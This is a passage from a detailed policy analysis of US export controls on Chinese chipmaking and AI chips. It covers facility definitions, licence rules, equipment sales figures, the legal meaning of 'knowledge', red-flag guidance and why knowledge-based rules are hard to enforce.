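The word "facility" also needed clarifying. The EAR's general definition, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022), covers a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) applies this definition to chip factories. If a campus has a 14-nanometre line in one building and a 28-nanometre line in another, the Bureau treats the buildings as two facilities. If both lines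 are in one building, the whole building comes under the rule, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. An etching machine for the 28-nanometre line may then need a licence because it shares a building with the 14-nanometre line.

In 2023 BIS replaced "semiconductor fabrication facility" with wording that covers any building where advanced-node chips are produced, because some companies had taken the old phrase to mean only the clean room. The new wording includes late product engineering and early manufacturing. It excludes buildings where chips are only developed, since BIS did not want to restrict every office in China that designs phone chips. It also excludes assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level.

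The boundary between development and production is still unclear. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing, Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reports that someone asked BIS about a research factory that makes only prototypes and does not sell them. BIS replied that it needed more information and suggested requesting an advisory opinion.

The table shows when section 744.23 requires a licence for goods that will help make chips in China. "Listed" goods are the chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the Commerce Control List. Other rules may also apply, for instance if the buyer is on the Entity List.

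| What the seller knows about the building | Listed chipmaking goods | Other goods, such as ordinary tubing |
|---|---|---|
| It produces advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
| It produces chips, but the seller does not know whether any are advanced-node | Licence | No licence |
| It produces only older chips | No licence | No licence |

A toolmaker that installs its own machines can often find out which row applies, but a distributor may not be able to. BIS told one commenter that a seller who knows some of its customers make older chips, but cannot trace all of its listed products, needs a licence for every shipment unless it can separate out the products that will not go into chipmaking in China. Another commenter pointed out that there can be many layers of buyers between a supplier of parts or materials and the factory. BIS acknowledged the difficulty and said the rule would have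 less effect on Chinese companies that are open about their capabilities.

Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the advanced factories. They argued that two sellers could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions, and the less cautious one would get the order. They also warned that a seller in doubt might abandon a lawful sale, or lose it while waiting for a licence it did not need. BIS said it preferred to name companies on the Entity List where it could, but that sellers would still have to check the rest themselves.

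### Shared sites and upgraded lines

A building-by-building rule requires the seller to know which building on a campus will use its product, and lawyers writing on JD Supra expected suppliers to have difficulty learning this. A machine weighing several tonnes goes to a prepared spot on a factory floor, but chemicals and small parts may go to a warehouse that serves the whole site. Baker McKenzie advises sellers to watch for red flags when they ship to an unrestricted building on the same campus as a restricted one.

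The buildings may also share work. Modern fabs carry wafers in sealed boxes on overhead rails, and an enclosed bridge can extend the rails into the next building. A factory could then print the difficult layers of a 7-nanometre chip in one building and the easy layers in the other. The EAR define production to include all stages of manufacture, so the control would probably cover both buildings. But a toolmaker selling to the second building would see a machine doing the kind of work that 28-nanometre chips also need, and would have to find out where the wafers came from.

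Separate companies can also work closely together. CXMT, a leading Chinese DRAM maker, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. CXJD has the same ultimate owner but was on none of the lists used by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee says the two companies support each other's work. CXJD bought from all five toolmakers that the committee investigated.

A production line can also change after the sale. Suppose a company sells etching machines for a real 28-nanometre line, and two years later the owner adds better measuring equipment and starts making 7-nanometre chips. The original sale remains lawful if the seller did not know of the plan at the time, but new shipments to the building will need a licence.

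In December 2024, BIS tried to make such conversions harder by adding controls on equipment that measures alignment between exposures, machines that deposit carbon hard masks, software that prepares designs for multi-patterning, and add-ons that make controlled DUV machines more productive. It also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, needs the same licence as the program. A factory that joins the Entity List may therefore be unable to renew software it already has. Fedasiuk and Torres consider these measures useful but too weak, because China already has many machines and its engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on them.

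The owner might also sell the machines. One commenter told BIS that Chinese foundries sometimes resell part or all of a production line to companies that make military products. BIS replied that such transfers within China already need its permission in the cases its rules cover, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help run the equipment. Those staff can notice that a machine has moved, but only while the owner lets them in.

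### Parts and servicing

Parts are harder to sort than whole machines. The seller of a vacuum valve on the Commerce Control List needs a licence if the valve will go into a new etching machine that a Chinese toolmaker is building for chip factories. This requirement comes from a separate paragraph of section 744.23, which is meant to stop China from developing its own tools. If the same valve is a spare for a finished machine, the section requires no licence when the machine is in a building that makes only older chips, but does require one when the building makes advanced-node chips. A distributor might sell the valve for all three uses under the same part number.

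The toolmaking paragraph originally covered every item under the EAR, including raw materials. BIS accepted that this was too broad and limited it to goods on the Commerce Control List. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that ordinary screws and tubing can now go to a Chinese toolmaker. They still need a licence if the seller knows they are for chipmaking at an advanced-node factory.

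Parts also pass through other countries. An American company might sell a listed component to a machine builder in Malaysia, whose product later goes into a tool made in China. BIS says the company needs a licence if it knows at the time of export where the component will end up, even if the component becomes part of a foreign product first. A commenter asked what happens if only a small, unknown share of the foreign products will reach restricted factories. BIS repeated that the requirement depends on what the exporter knows and did not give a minimum share.

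These sales matter because toolmakers buy many of their components, often half or more, according to the House committee. Without these sales, Chinese toolmakers would have to replace those parts as well as design the machines. The committee wants BIS to restrict important components and to ask the industry each year which ones those are.

The same question arises each time an engineer services a machine. Fedasiuk and Torres report that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work at the factory. US rules bar Americans from servicing equipment at advanced-node factories without a licence, but the 2023 revision exempts those who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. It also allows servicing at factories that make only older chips. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences covering its Chinese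 repair subsidiaries and two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee reviewed. But ASML can usually send parts from the Netherlands without BIS approval, so the machines may still have been repaired.

Fedasiuk and Torres recommend that allied governments stop ASML from servicing any immersion machine in China that can produce near-frontier chips. Without service, the machines already there would wear down, including those making ordinary chips. ASML would also lose its best way to see how customers use its products.

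### What the sales figures show

The House committee obtained data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and made up 39 per cent of their total revenue. China's share of revenue ranged from 36 per cent at ASML and Applied Materials to 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron, according to TrendForce (2025).

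The change is clearest in lithography. The table gives China's share of the machines that ASML sold, by number of units.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of them then fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The United States restricted that model only for selected advanced factories. Buyers said they wanted it for older chips. It suits 28-nanometre production, but it can also help make 7-nanometre chips. The committee suspects that some of these machines went to advanced lines, but it cannot confirm this from its sales figures, which list the buyers but not the wafers the machines process.

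ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, so a 70 per cent share means that about 90 went to China. At 275 wafers an hour, each could make 2.4 million exposures a year, and Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. This is an upper limit, because the 2.4 million figure assumes that a machine never stops, and the conclusion assumes that none of the machines makes older chips.

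Huawei would need far less. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI processor dies. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of 650 square millimetres, so 100,000 wafers would be enough even if only one in five dies worked. Lithography machines alone are therefore unlikely to hold Huawei back, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory might. The US government put Huawei's domestic production at no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. An outside estimate of 800,000 assumed that Huawei would rely largely on stockpiled parts made abroad.

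The committee also found that BIS had approved many sales to SMIC. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nanometres and below. Few machines fit that description if the same equipment can serve a 28-nanometre line. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The data did not show which equipment the applications covered, but the committee thought it very unlikely that BIS had approved advanced tools.

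### The toolmakers' case

The toolmakers mainly reply that these sales were legal. Each told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee neither looked for violations nor alleged any, although BIS has separately penalised Applied Materials. The committee's term "restricted" includes companies on Pentagon and Treasury lists that do not in themselves forbid selling them machines.

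Factories that make older chips are also a large, ordinary market for chipmaking tools. Most of the world's capacity for logic chips is at nodes above 16/14 nanometres, and these chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery. BIS designed its rules to leave most of that trade unrestricted. Some toolmakers told the committee that their sales to China jumped because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023 and the companies filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022.

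Lam Research's sales show why a customer's status at the time of sale can be a poor guide. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that newer firms had taken over from the restricted ones. Lam may have had no legal reason to refuse the newer firms, and the figures do not show what it knew about their plans.

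American companies also argue that foreign rivals will take any business they lose. Commenters on the 2022 rule said that similar tools were available abroad and that customers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. BIS now considers licence applications case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. The committee's data give the argument some support. In 2024, the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies then under restrictions, while Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The committee concluded that allied governments should adopt the American limits and, like Fedasiuk and Torres, called for countrywide controls. The proposed MATCH Act would impose such controls on some tools.

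The argument is stronger for some machines than for others. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, and Chinese toolmakers raised their share of their home market from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. ASML ships about 90 per cent of the world's immersion machines, so a Dutch ban would leave Chinese buyers with few alternatives. One might be a Chinese immersion machine that SMIC has been testing. Fedasiuk and Torres cite it as a 28-nanometre tool used on 7-nanometre chips, but SMIC could keep it under a ban on foreign machines.

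## What does the law count as knowledge?

Under the EAR, a seller can "know" something without being sure of it. The definition in section 772.1 covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also covers "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence," as quoted by Compliance Enforcement, a New York University blog. The same definition applies to rules that use the phrase "reason to know" or "reason to believe."

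Suppose a distributor sells processors that will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It has positive knowledge of that use if the purchase order names the machine. If the machine doesn't exist yet but the buyer has a firm contract to build it with these processors, the use is substantially certain. The distributor may also be aware of a high probability of that use without being told, for instance if the delivery address is a supercomputing centre and the buyer keeps asking how to link thousands of processors.

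The government can rarely prove directly what someone was aware of, so the definition allows it to infer awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The distributor consciously disregards a known fact if it recognises the address and ships anyway. It wilfully avoids facts if it asks the buyer to leave the address off the paperwork. Carelessly overlooking the address is neither conscious disregard nor wilful avoidance.

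The formula comes from a 1988 amendment to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. Companies often paid bribes through agents, and executives could avoid asking where the money went. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, recounts the history in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* on a 2004 proposal. Congress replaced an older "reason to know" standard and made clear that mere negligence would not count as knowledge. The export rules borrowed the formula in 1991 but left out the bribery law's protection for a person who actually believes that the circumstance does not exist. The Commerce Department has since used nearly the same words in *Knowingly* (eCFR), which applies to chipmakers that receive federal subsidies.

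### When a company knows something

The definition fits an individual better than a company. BIS once charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, and Export Law Blog pointed out that the definition doesn't specify when a company knows something. BIS's guidance partly fills this gap by allowing what one employee knows to count as the firm's knowledge. This matters in cases such as the one against Cadence, a maker of chip-design software.

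A company's knowledge is harder to determine when its employees know different facts. A salesperson may know that the processors are going to a certain laboratory, while an engineer in another country knows that the laboratory is building a supercomputer. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, told BIS in 2004 that collecting and connecting such facts could affect thousands of employees in 90 or more countries. GW Thompson Law raises a similar problem with outside tip-offs that the recipient may never have read. Going by the definition's wording, an unread warning is weak evidence of awareness unless someone chose not to read it.

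### Red flags and the duty to ask

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains how sellers should act under this definition. If nothing in the information a seller receives looks suspicious, the seller can rely on what the customer says and repeat it in export documents. It has no duty to check those statements unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it.

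A red flag creates a duty to ask about the use, the user or the destination. BIS lists 29 examples and says there are others. The oldest are general, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, or a customer who declines routine installation. Many of the newer ones concern chips:

- A factory that makes only older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- A distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that the supplier would normally customise for the user.
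- A new customer has the same senior managers or lead engineers as a company on the Entity List.
- A new customer wants a product that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List.

After asking about a red flag, the seller must look at all the information again and decide whether it explains the flag. In 2004 BIS gave the example of a buyer who suddenly changes the delivery address, which the seller could resolve by establishing that a fire had damaged the original building. If doubts remain, the seller should drop the sale or send BIS everything relevant, usually in a licence application. Going ahead with an unresolved flag is not automatically a violation, but BIS may later conclude that the seller had knowledge.

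A toolmaker cannot clear one of the flags through its own inquiries. If a bridge or tunnel connects an older chip factory to an advanced one, BIS treats the two buildings as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that resolves the matter. In practice this flag comes close to a presumption, although BIS says the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. In November 2025, BIS suspended another flag for a year. That flag would make a seller that knows of a restricted owner work out the owner's percentage stake or, if it can't, get any licence required.

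"Self-blinding" means cutting off information that would normally reach the firm. For example, a company might instruct its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. BIS warns that such a policy does not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. Having no procedure for getting employees' suspicions to senior officials can also be a form of self-blinding. But a seller who sees no red flag and doesn't investigate complies with the guidance.

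### Licences, civil penalties and crimes

Knowledge plays a different part in deciding whether a sale needed a licence, whether BIS can impose a civil penalty and whether a court can convict.

An end-use control, unlike an item-based one, required a licence for a sale only if the seller knew of the restricted use, under the EAR's definition of knowledge.

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed sale even if the seller made an honest mistake. A federal appeals court accepted this kind of strict liability in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Rules that include a knowledge requirement still require proof of it, so in an end-use case BIS has to prove what the seller was aware of. The maximum civil penalty is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

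A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

| What the seller did | Licence needed? | Civil penalty possible? | Conviction possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a controlled AI chip to China after honestly misreading its performance figures | Yes | Yes | No |
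| Sent an ordinary processor to China with no sign that it would go into a supercomputer | No | No | No |
| Sent the same processor, aware that a supercomputer was highly probable but not that the law restricted this | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Sent the same processor, aware of both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"High probability" is also easy to confuse with the standard of proof. It refers to how likely the seller thought the restricted use was, while the standard of proof is how sure the judge or jury must be about the seller's state of mind. In a civil case, BIS has to show it is more likely than not that the seller was aware of a high probability of restricted use. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

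### General Prohibition 10

Most knowledge-based rules concern what the buyer will do, but General Prohibition 10 also covers violations that have already happened. It bars anyone from selling, buying, financing, moving, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation involving it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended.

A toolmaker that repairs an etching machine for a Chinese factory commits a new violation if it knows that someone else exported the machine without a required licence, even if the machine now makes only ordinary chips. BIS therefore treats uncertainty about a machine's licence history as a red flag. A request to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work is also a red flag.

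Boeing objected in 2004 that this prohibition could endanger passengers. A maintenance company that learned of a possible violation would have to stop servicing a lawfully exported aircraft that an airline was still flying. Boeing thought even the "high probability" threshold was too low where flight safety was at stake.

A seller that has made a statement to BIS must also report a later change in a material fact or intention, because the violations section of the EAR, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), treats such statements as continuing in effect.

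On 13 May 2025, BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to AI chips designed in China. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and told industry that such chips were probably designed or made in breach of US rules, for instance by using American software or equipment without a licence. A company that bought or used one without BIS's permission therefore risked a penalty, even if it was in a third country and had no part in making the chip. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules, then changed this to a warning about the risks. The notice made it much harder for later buyers to say they were unaware of a high probability that the chips had been made in breach of US rules.

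### The May 2025 red flags for AI chips

The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 red flags for sellers of restricted AI chips and the servers that contain them. Several concern the customer, which may have bought no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or bought far more afterwards. It may give a home address for an order too large for personal use, or share an address with a restricted company. Others concern the data centre, which may be unable to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. A cloud provider may be unable to confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China.

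Some of these signs are much stronger than others. A data centre without enough electricity for the servers is probably not their real destination. But the first sign, a lack of purchases before October 2022, applies to every company founded since then, including every cloud company started in response to ChatGPT's release that November.

BIS also recommended checks on new customers before any red flag appears. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get a signed statement of the end user and end use. They should ask the data centre to confirm in writing that it can run the servers, and preferably visit it or send an independent auditor. Under the older guidance, a seller could rely on what the customer said if there were no red flags. BIS now asks sellers of AI chips to look for problems, and a customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag.

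BIS suggested extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. That is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100-class chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of about 750 chips, around a tenth of that number.

The guidance also covered companies that rent out chips for training AI models. A seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few chip sellers are likely to know what a tenant's finished model will do. The 2026 rule instead depends on the tenant's headquarters and the amount of computing power, which are easier to find out.

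### The 2004 proposal

BIS once tried to lower the threshold for knowledge. In October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed four changes to the definition:

1. A seller would know a fact if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that the fact was more likely than not.
2. "More likely than not" would replace "high probability" in the test of the seller's own awareness.
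3. BIS could infer awareness from other evidence besides conscious disregard and wilful avoidance.
4. "Conscious disregard of facts known to a person" would become "conscious disregard of facts."

The new definition would not have applied to criminal liability. BIS also wanted to expand its list of red flags from 12 to 23 and to make the duty to inquire depend on the seller's position. A manufacturer negotiating the sale of custom equipment would have had to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods.

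In return, BIS offered a safe harbour, a procedure that would protect a careful seller from penalties. The seller had to follow the ordinary licence rules, check the lists of restricted parties, resolve any red flags and send BIS a written report before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, ask for more information, take more time or issue a notice letter requiring a licence. The protection would not cover a seller who was actually aware that the restricted use was more likely than not, or who left relevant facts out of the report.

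BIS said the new wording would not change its policy or practice. In its experience, companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. Under either definition, a seller with worrying facts would apply for a licence or drop the deal, and a seller with no such facts would need no licence. BIS counted only 149 businesses that applied in 2003 for licences that depended on this kind of knowledge.

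Most of the 18 written comments opposed the new definition. David Kirby, who worked at CustomsPoint, thought ordinary people would read "more likely than not" as 51 per cent or more and "high probability" as perhaps 80 to 100 per cent. The Semiconductor Industry Association compared the new threshold to a coin flip and asked BIS to withdraw everything except the red flags. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, another part of the federal government, also rejected the idea that the definition was only a clarification, citing court decisions that treat the two phrases as different standards.

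The coalition of trade associations objected more to the "reasonable person" test. Negligence means failing to do what a reasonable person would do, so under this test a merely careless seller would have "knowledge." The American Bar Association's international law section thought the test would leave little practical difference between knowledge and strict liability.

The lawyers also had a good answer to BIS's point about company practice. Companies may stop at "more likely than not" because doing so leaves them a margin of safety below the legal threshold. If BIS lowered the threshold, they would have to stop sooner to keep that margin. BIS may have been right about how careful exporters behaved, but the definition also determines which less careful exporters BIS can penalise.

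Few commenters found the safe harbour useful. A seller could not apply for a licence while BIS was considering its report, and BIS had no firm deadline. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose members included Intel and IBM, pointed out that companies with doubts could already apply for a licence. If they didn't need one, BIS would return the application, which gave them much the same reassurance as the safe harbour.

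Several technology companies and associations wanted a simpler safe harbour for cheap, uncontrolled goods. A seller would only have to check the customer against the government's lists, and beyond that would be liable only if it actually knew of a problem. This would have saved a lot of work on cables and common components. It would also have protected sellers of the kind of ordinary chips investigators later found in Russian missiles, as long as the buyer was not on a list.

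At a public meeting in March 2005, BIS officials said they were still considering the comments. BIS never adopted the proposal. The definition still uses "high probability," and the red-flag guidance did not change between 1997 and 2013. The proposal would have removed the guidance's statement that it does not change or interpret the EAR, but that statement is still there.

### One order under both definitions

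Suppose an American distributor gets an order for 24,000 ordinary server processors from a server maker in China. Each processor can do up to 5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so together they could reach 120 petaflops. If they all went into one compact system, it would exceed the supercomputer threshold of 100 petaflops. The buyer says it will put them in servers for several cloud companies. But the distributor knows that the buyer also builds machines for a Chinese supercomputing centre, which is a red flag.

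The distributor asks for details. The buyer names some cloud companies but shows no contracts, and the export manager puts the chance of a supercomputer at 60 per cent. Under BIS's guidance, the manager should drop the sale or apply for a licence. If the manager ships anyway, it is unclear whether the distributor had knowledge under the present definition, because 60 per cent may not be a "high" probability. It clearly had knowledge under the 2004 definition, and the safe harbour would not have protected it, because the manager was actually aware that a supercomputer was more likely than not.

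The table compares this case with three others. The percentages are only illustrations, because neither definition uses numbers.

| What happens at the distributor | Knowledge under the present definition? | Knowledge under the 2004 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager puts the chance of a supercomputer at 60 per cent | Unclear, probably not | Yes |
| The manager never adds up the processors and thinks a supercomputer unlikely, but a reasonable distributor would say 60 per cent | No | Yes |
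| The manager strongly suspects a supercomputer and tells staff not to ask who the final customers are | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer supplies convincing forged contracts with cloud companies | No | No |

The 2004 proposal would have mattered most in the second case, where the manager is careless but honest. The safe harbour might have protected this distributor, but only if it had noticed the red flag and reported it before shipping. In the last case, the buyer gets its processors under either definition, and the distributor breaks no rule.

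## Why are knowledge-based rules hard to enforce?

If BIS suspects that a distributor of processors knew a buyer's contracts were forged, it has to find out where the processors went and then prove what the distributor knew when it shipped them. Finding the processors usually means getting into a building abroad. Proving what the distributor knew usually takes internal emails or an employee who will talk.

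### The buyer holds the facts

The buyer knows how it plans to use the chips, but the seller knows only what the buyer has told it and whatever it can observe. An honest buyer and a dishonest one can sign the same statement of end use, so the seller can use the signature to distinguish them only if lying is risky. A military laboratory in China has little to fear from an American regulator if it lies, because all it is likely to lose is a supplier that was never legally allowed to sell to it.

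In January 2019, Cadence asked Central South CAD Center, a Chinese customer, for a letter confirming that its purchases involved no prohibited use or user. The customer was an alias of a restricted military university. Brent Carlson, a compliance consultant who analyses the case on NYU's enforcement blog, notes that Cadence later obtained a similar assurance from Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with links to the university. Phytium said that its products did not support military items. But according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Phytium has publicly confirmed supplying processors for the TianHe supercomputers, which the US government believes serve nuclear weapons work.

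A seller can also learn little from a buyer's stated purpose, even when it is true. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, gives examples from Chinese contracts. A state research institute bought four Nvidia A100 processors for a "refined communications management platform." Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking hardware for medical AI. The university has indirect ties to the defence industry, but its hospital may well want the equipment for medicine.

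### Resale separates the facts from the company BIS can reach

A seller usually knows only about its direct customer. If that customer resells the chips, the next buyer makes its promises to the reseller, and the original seller may never hear of them. The EAR still apply to the chips after they are resold, so a reseller that knows of a restricted use needs a licence too. But a small trading company in another country may have no office or property in the United States, and BIS can do little more than put it on a list. Penalties would hurt the American exporter more, but it may genuinely not know about the restricted use.

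*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on export data obtained from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips investigators keep finding in Russian weapons. The four companies' exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and their exports to Armenia in 2023 were nearly 12 times those of 2021. Researchers had already identified companies in both countries that helped Russia get chips. By the end of 2023, Russian imports of the goods most needed on the battlefield had largely recovered to pre-war levels, according to the KSE Institute in Kyiv.

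A twelvefold increase in chip exports to Armenia is strong evidence that someone is reselling chips to Russia, but much weaker evidence about any one order, since Armenian companies also buy chips for their own use. An exporter could conclude from the total that many of its chips were being resold to Russia and still not know which customer was responsible.

### Asking questions can cost the sale

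A seller that questions a customer delays the order and may lose it to a rival that asks less. Applied Materials faced this risk after BIS told it in September 2020 that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. While its applications were pending, a manager warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door," according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The company expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in sales of one type of machine, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Applied Materials knew who its customer was, but a seller with only a vague suspicion faces the same commercial pressure and has less reason to resist it.

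Asking the buyer questions can also create liability for the seller. A worrying answer is a red flag that the seller must resolve, whereas a seller that saw nothing odd and never thought to ask could have shipped the order.

When an exporter has broken the rules unwittingly, BIS officials try to "knowledge them up," as one of them told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They explain the violation and say they expect more care in future. The company then can't easily plead ignorance about that buyer again, but the buyer already has the first shipment and may be using another name.

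The employee who knows the most about a customer is often the one who profits from the sale. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions, and some of them hid facts about their customer from the company's compliance staff.

How well a penalty deters companies depends on how likely it is. Suppose a company can make a profit of $200,000 on a doubtful order worth $1 million. With a penalty of twice the order's value, or $2 million, a company that cared only about money would break even at a 10 per cent chance of having to pay. With a penalty of half the order's value, the break-even chance would be 40 per cent. Prison, bad publicity and the loss of export privileges all strengthen the deterrent. But to impose a penalty under a knowledge-based rule, BIS has to discover the diversion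 and prove what the company knew, so the chance of a penalty may be quite small.

### The evidence is abroad

BIS can subpoena an American exporter's records, but the contracts, server rooms and witnesses that would settle a case are often in the buyer's country. Even Cadence, which cooperated with investigators, received only partial credit for doing so because, according to the Justice Department, it failed to volunteer relevant communications and to arrange interviews with certain employees in China.

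Chinese law makes such help risky. A law firm's analysis in Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Penalty Shows US Expects Cooperation Despite Conflicts with Chinese Law* (2025) suggests one reason why prosecutors obtained a guilty plea from the American parent for what its Chinese employees did. A plea from the subsidiary may have been impractical because a Chinese company that admitted to breaking US rules against China could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Cadence could search the subsidiary's emails because it owned the company, but an exporter usually can't search those of an independent reseller.

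BIS also sends officials to visit buyers. In about a quarter of these visits, the officials find a violation or a false statement, or can't verify the facts. An unverified result may only mean that the officials couldn't find the company. That is a good reason to stop selling to it, but it doesn't prove that the exporter knew anything was wrong.

### BIS has few inspectors and old computers

The best account of BIS's resources is the Senate investigation, which uses figures from 2024, when BIS had a budget of $191 million. Congress raised this to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, still less than the penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials that year. Adjusted for inflation, the budget for BIS's main export-control work barely changed between 2010 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, US goods exports grew by 58 per cent, and licence cases rose from about 20,000 a year to more than 40,000.

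BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries, and an analyst in Canada. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it carried out 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion, or about 650 a year across 48 countries. Five of the checks were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Agents made short trips to countries outside the officers' areas, and a team of two could do 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS had the resources to send a team to any one country only once every two or three years, so a reseller there could open, trade and close between visits.

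The language barrier with China was also a problem. A former BIS official told a House committee that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there.

BIS's main computer systems date from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." would miss a company listed as "Incorporated." Investigators had to open each file because their software could not search the text inside documents. To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches and combine the results in Excel. These limits make knowledge-based rules harder to enforce because the evidence against a seller often consists of small facts in different files, such as an address in one licence application and a director's name in another. BIS estimated that new systems would cost $100 million and asked for about $75 million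 more each year for staff and other needs.

The subcommittee didn't accept that money was the only problem. BIS had the power to require compliance programmes and outside audits, but preferred voluntary cooperation. Between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the programmes of only four chip-related companies, none of them among the four large chipmakers. It also warned that the Senate inquiry might make those chipmakers less willing to cooperate. BIS argued that voluntary methods let it ask companies for quick changes when smugglers changed their tactics. The subcommittee found that the chipmakers did respond quickly to specific requests, but a company that waits for BIS to ask will mostly learn of a problem after the chips have gone.

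### How likely is it that a flagged order is restricted?

Better staff and computers would help BIS find more diverted chips, but a seller still has to decide what a red flag means before it ships. Suppose a distributor receives 10,000 orders, and 100 of them are for a restricted use. A certain red flag, such as a new customer with no website, appears in 60 of those 100. It also appears in 495 of the 9,900 honest orders, or 5 per cent. The distributor therefore has 555 flagged orders, and the share that is restricted is:

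60 ÷ (60 + 495) = 10.8 per cent

This is a fairly good red flag, because a restricted order is 12 times as likely as an honest one to show it. But honest orders are 99 times as common as restricted ones, so about eight of every nine flagged orders are honest.

Few people would call 11 per cent a "high probability." Under BIS's guidance the distributor must still ask about each of the 555 orders, since the duty to ask begins well below the threshold for knowledge. Suppose 80 per cent of the honest buyers give convincing answers, and so do half of the dishonest ones, perhaps with forged papers. The distributor then can't resolve 99 honest orders and 30 restricted ones. Each of these now has a 23 per cent chance of being restricted, which still doesn't sound high.

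A careful distributor will refuse all 129 orders or apply for licences. This stops 30 restricted orders but also loses or delays 99 legitimate ones. Although the distributor has followed the guidance and broken no rule, the other 70 restricted orders go through, 40 because they never raised the flag and 30 because the buyers had good answers.

If a less careful distributor ships the 129 orders, BIS may have trouble proving knowledge for any of them. Ignoring an unresolved flag looks like conscious disregard, but the distributor can reply that most such orders are legitimate and that it thought this one was too. BIS has an advantage in practice because it usually investigates an order after learning that something went wrong, when a missing website looks much more suspicious than it did among 554 other flagged orders.

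The result changes quickly as the number of flags increases. The table assumes that each flag appears in 60 per cent of restricted orders and 5 per cent of honest ones, independently of the others.

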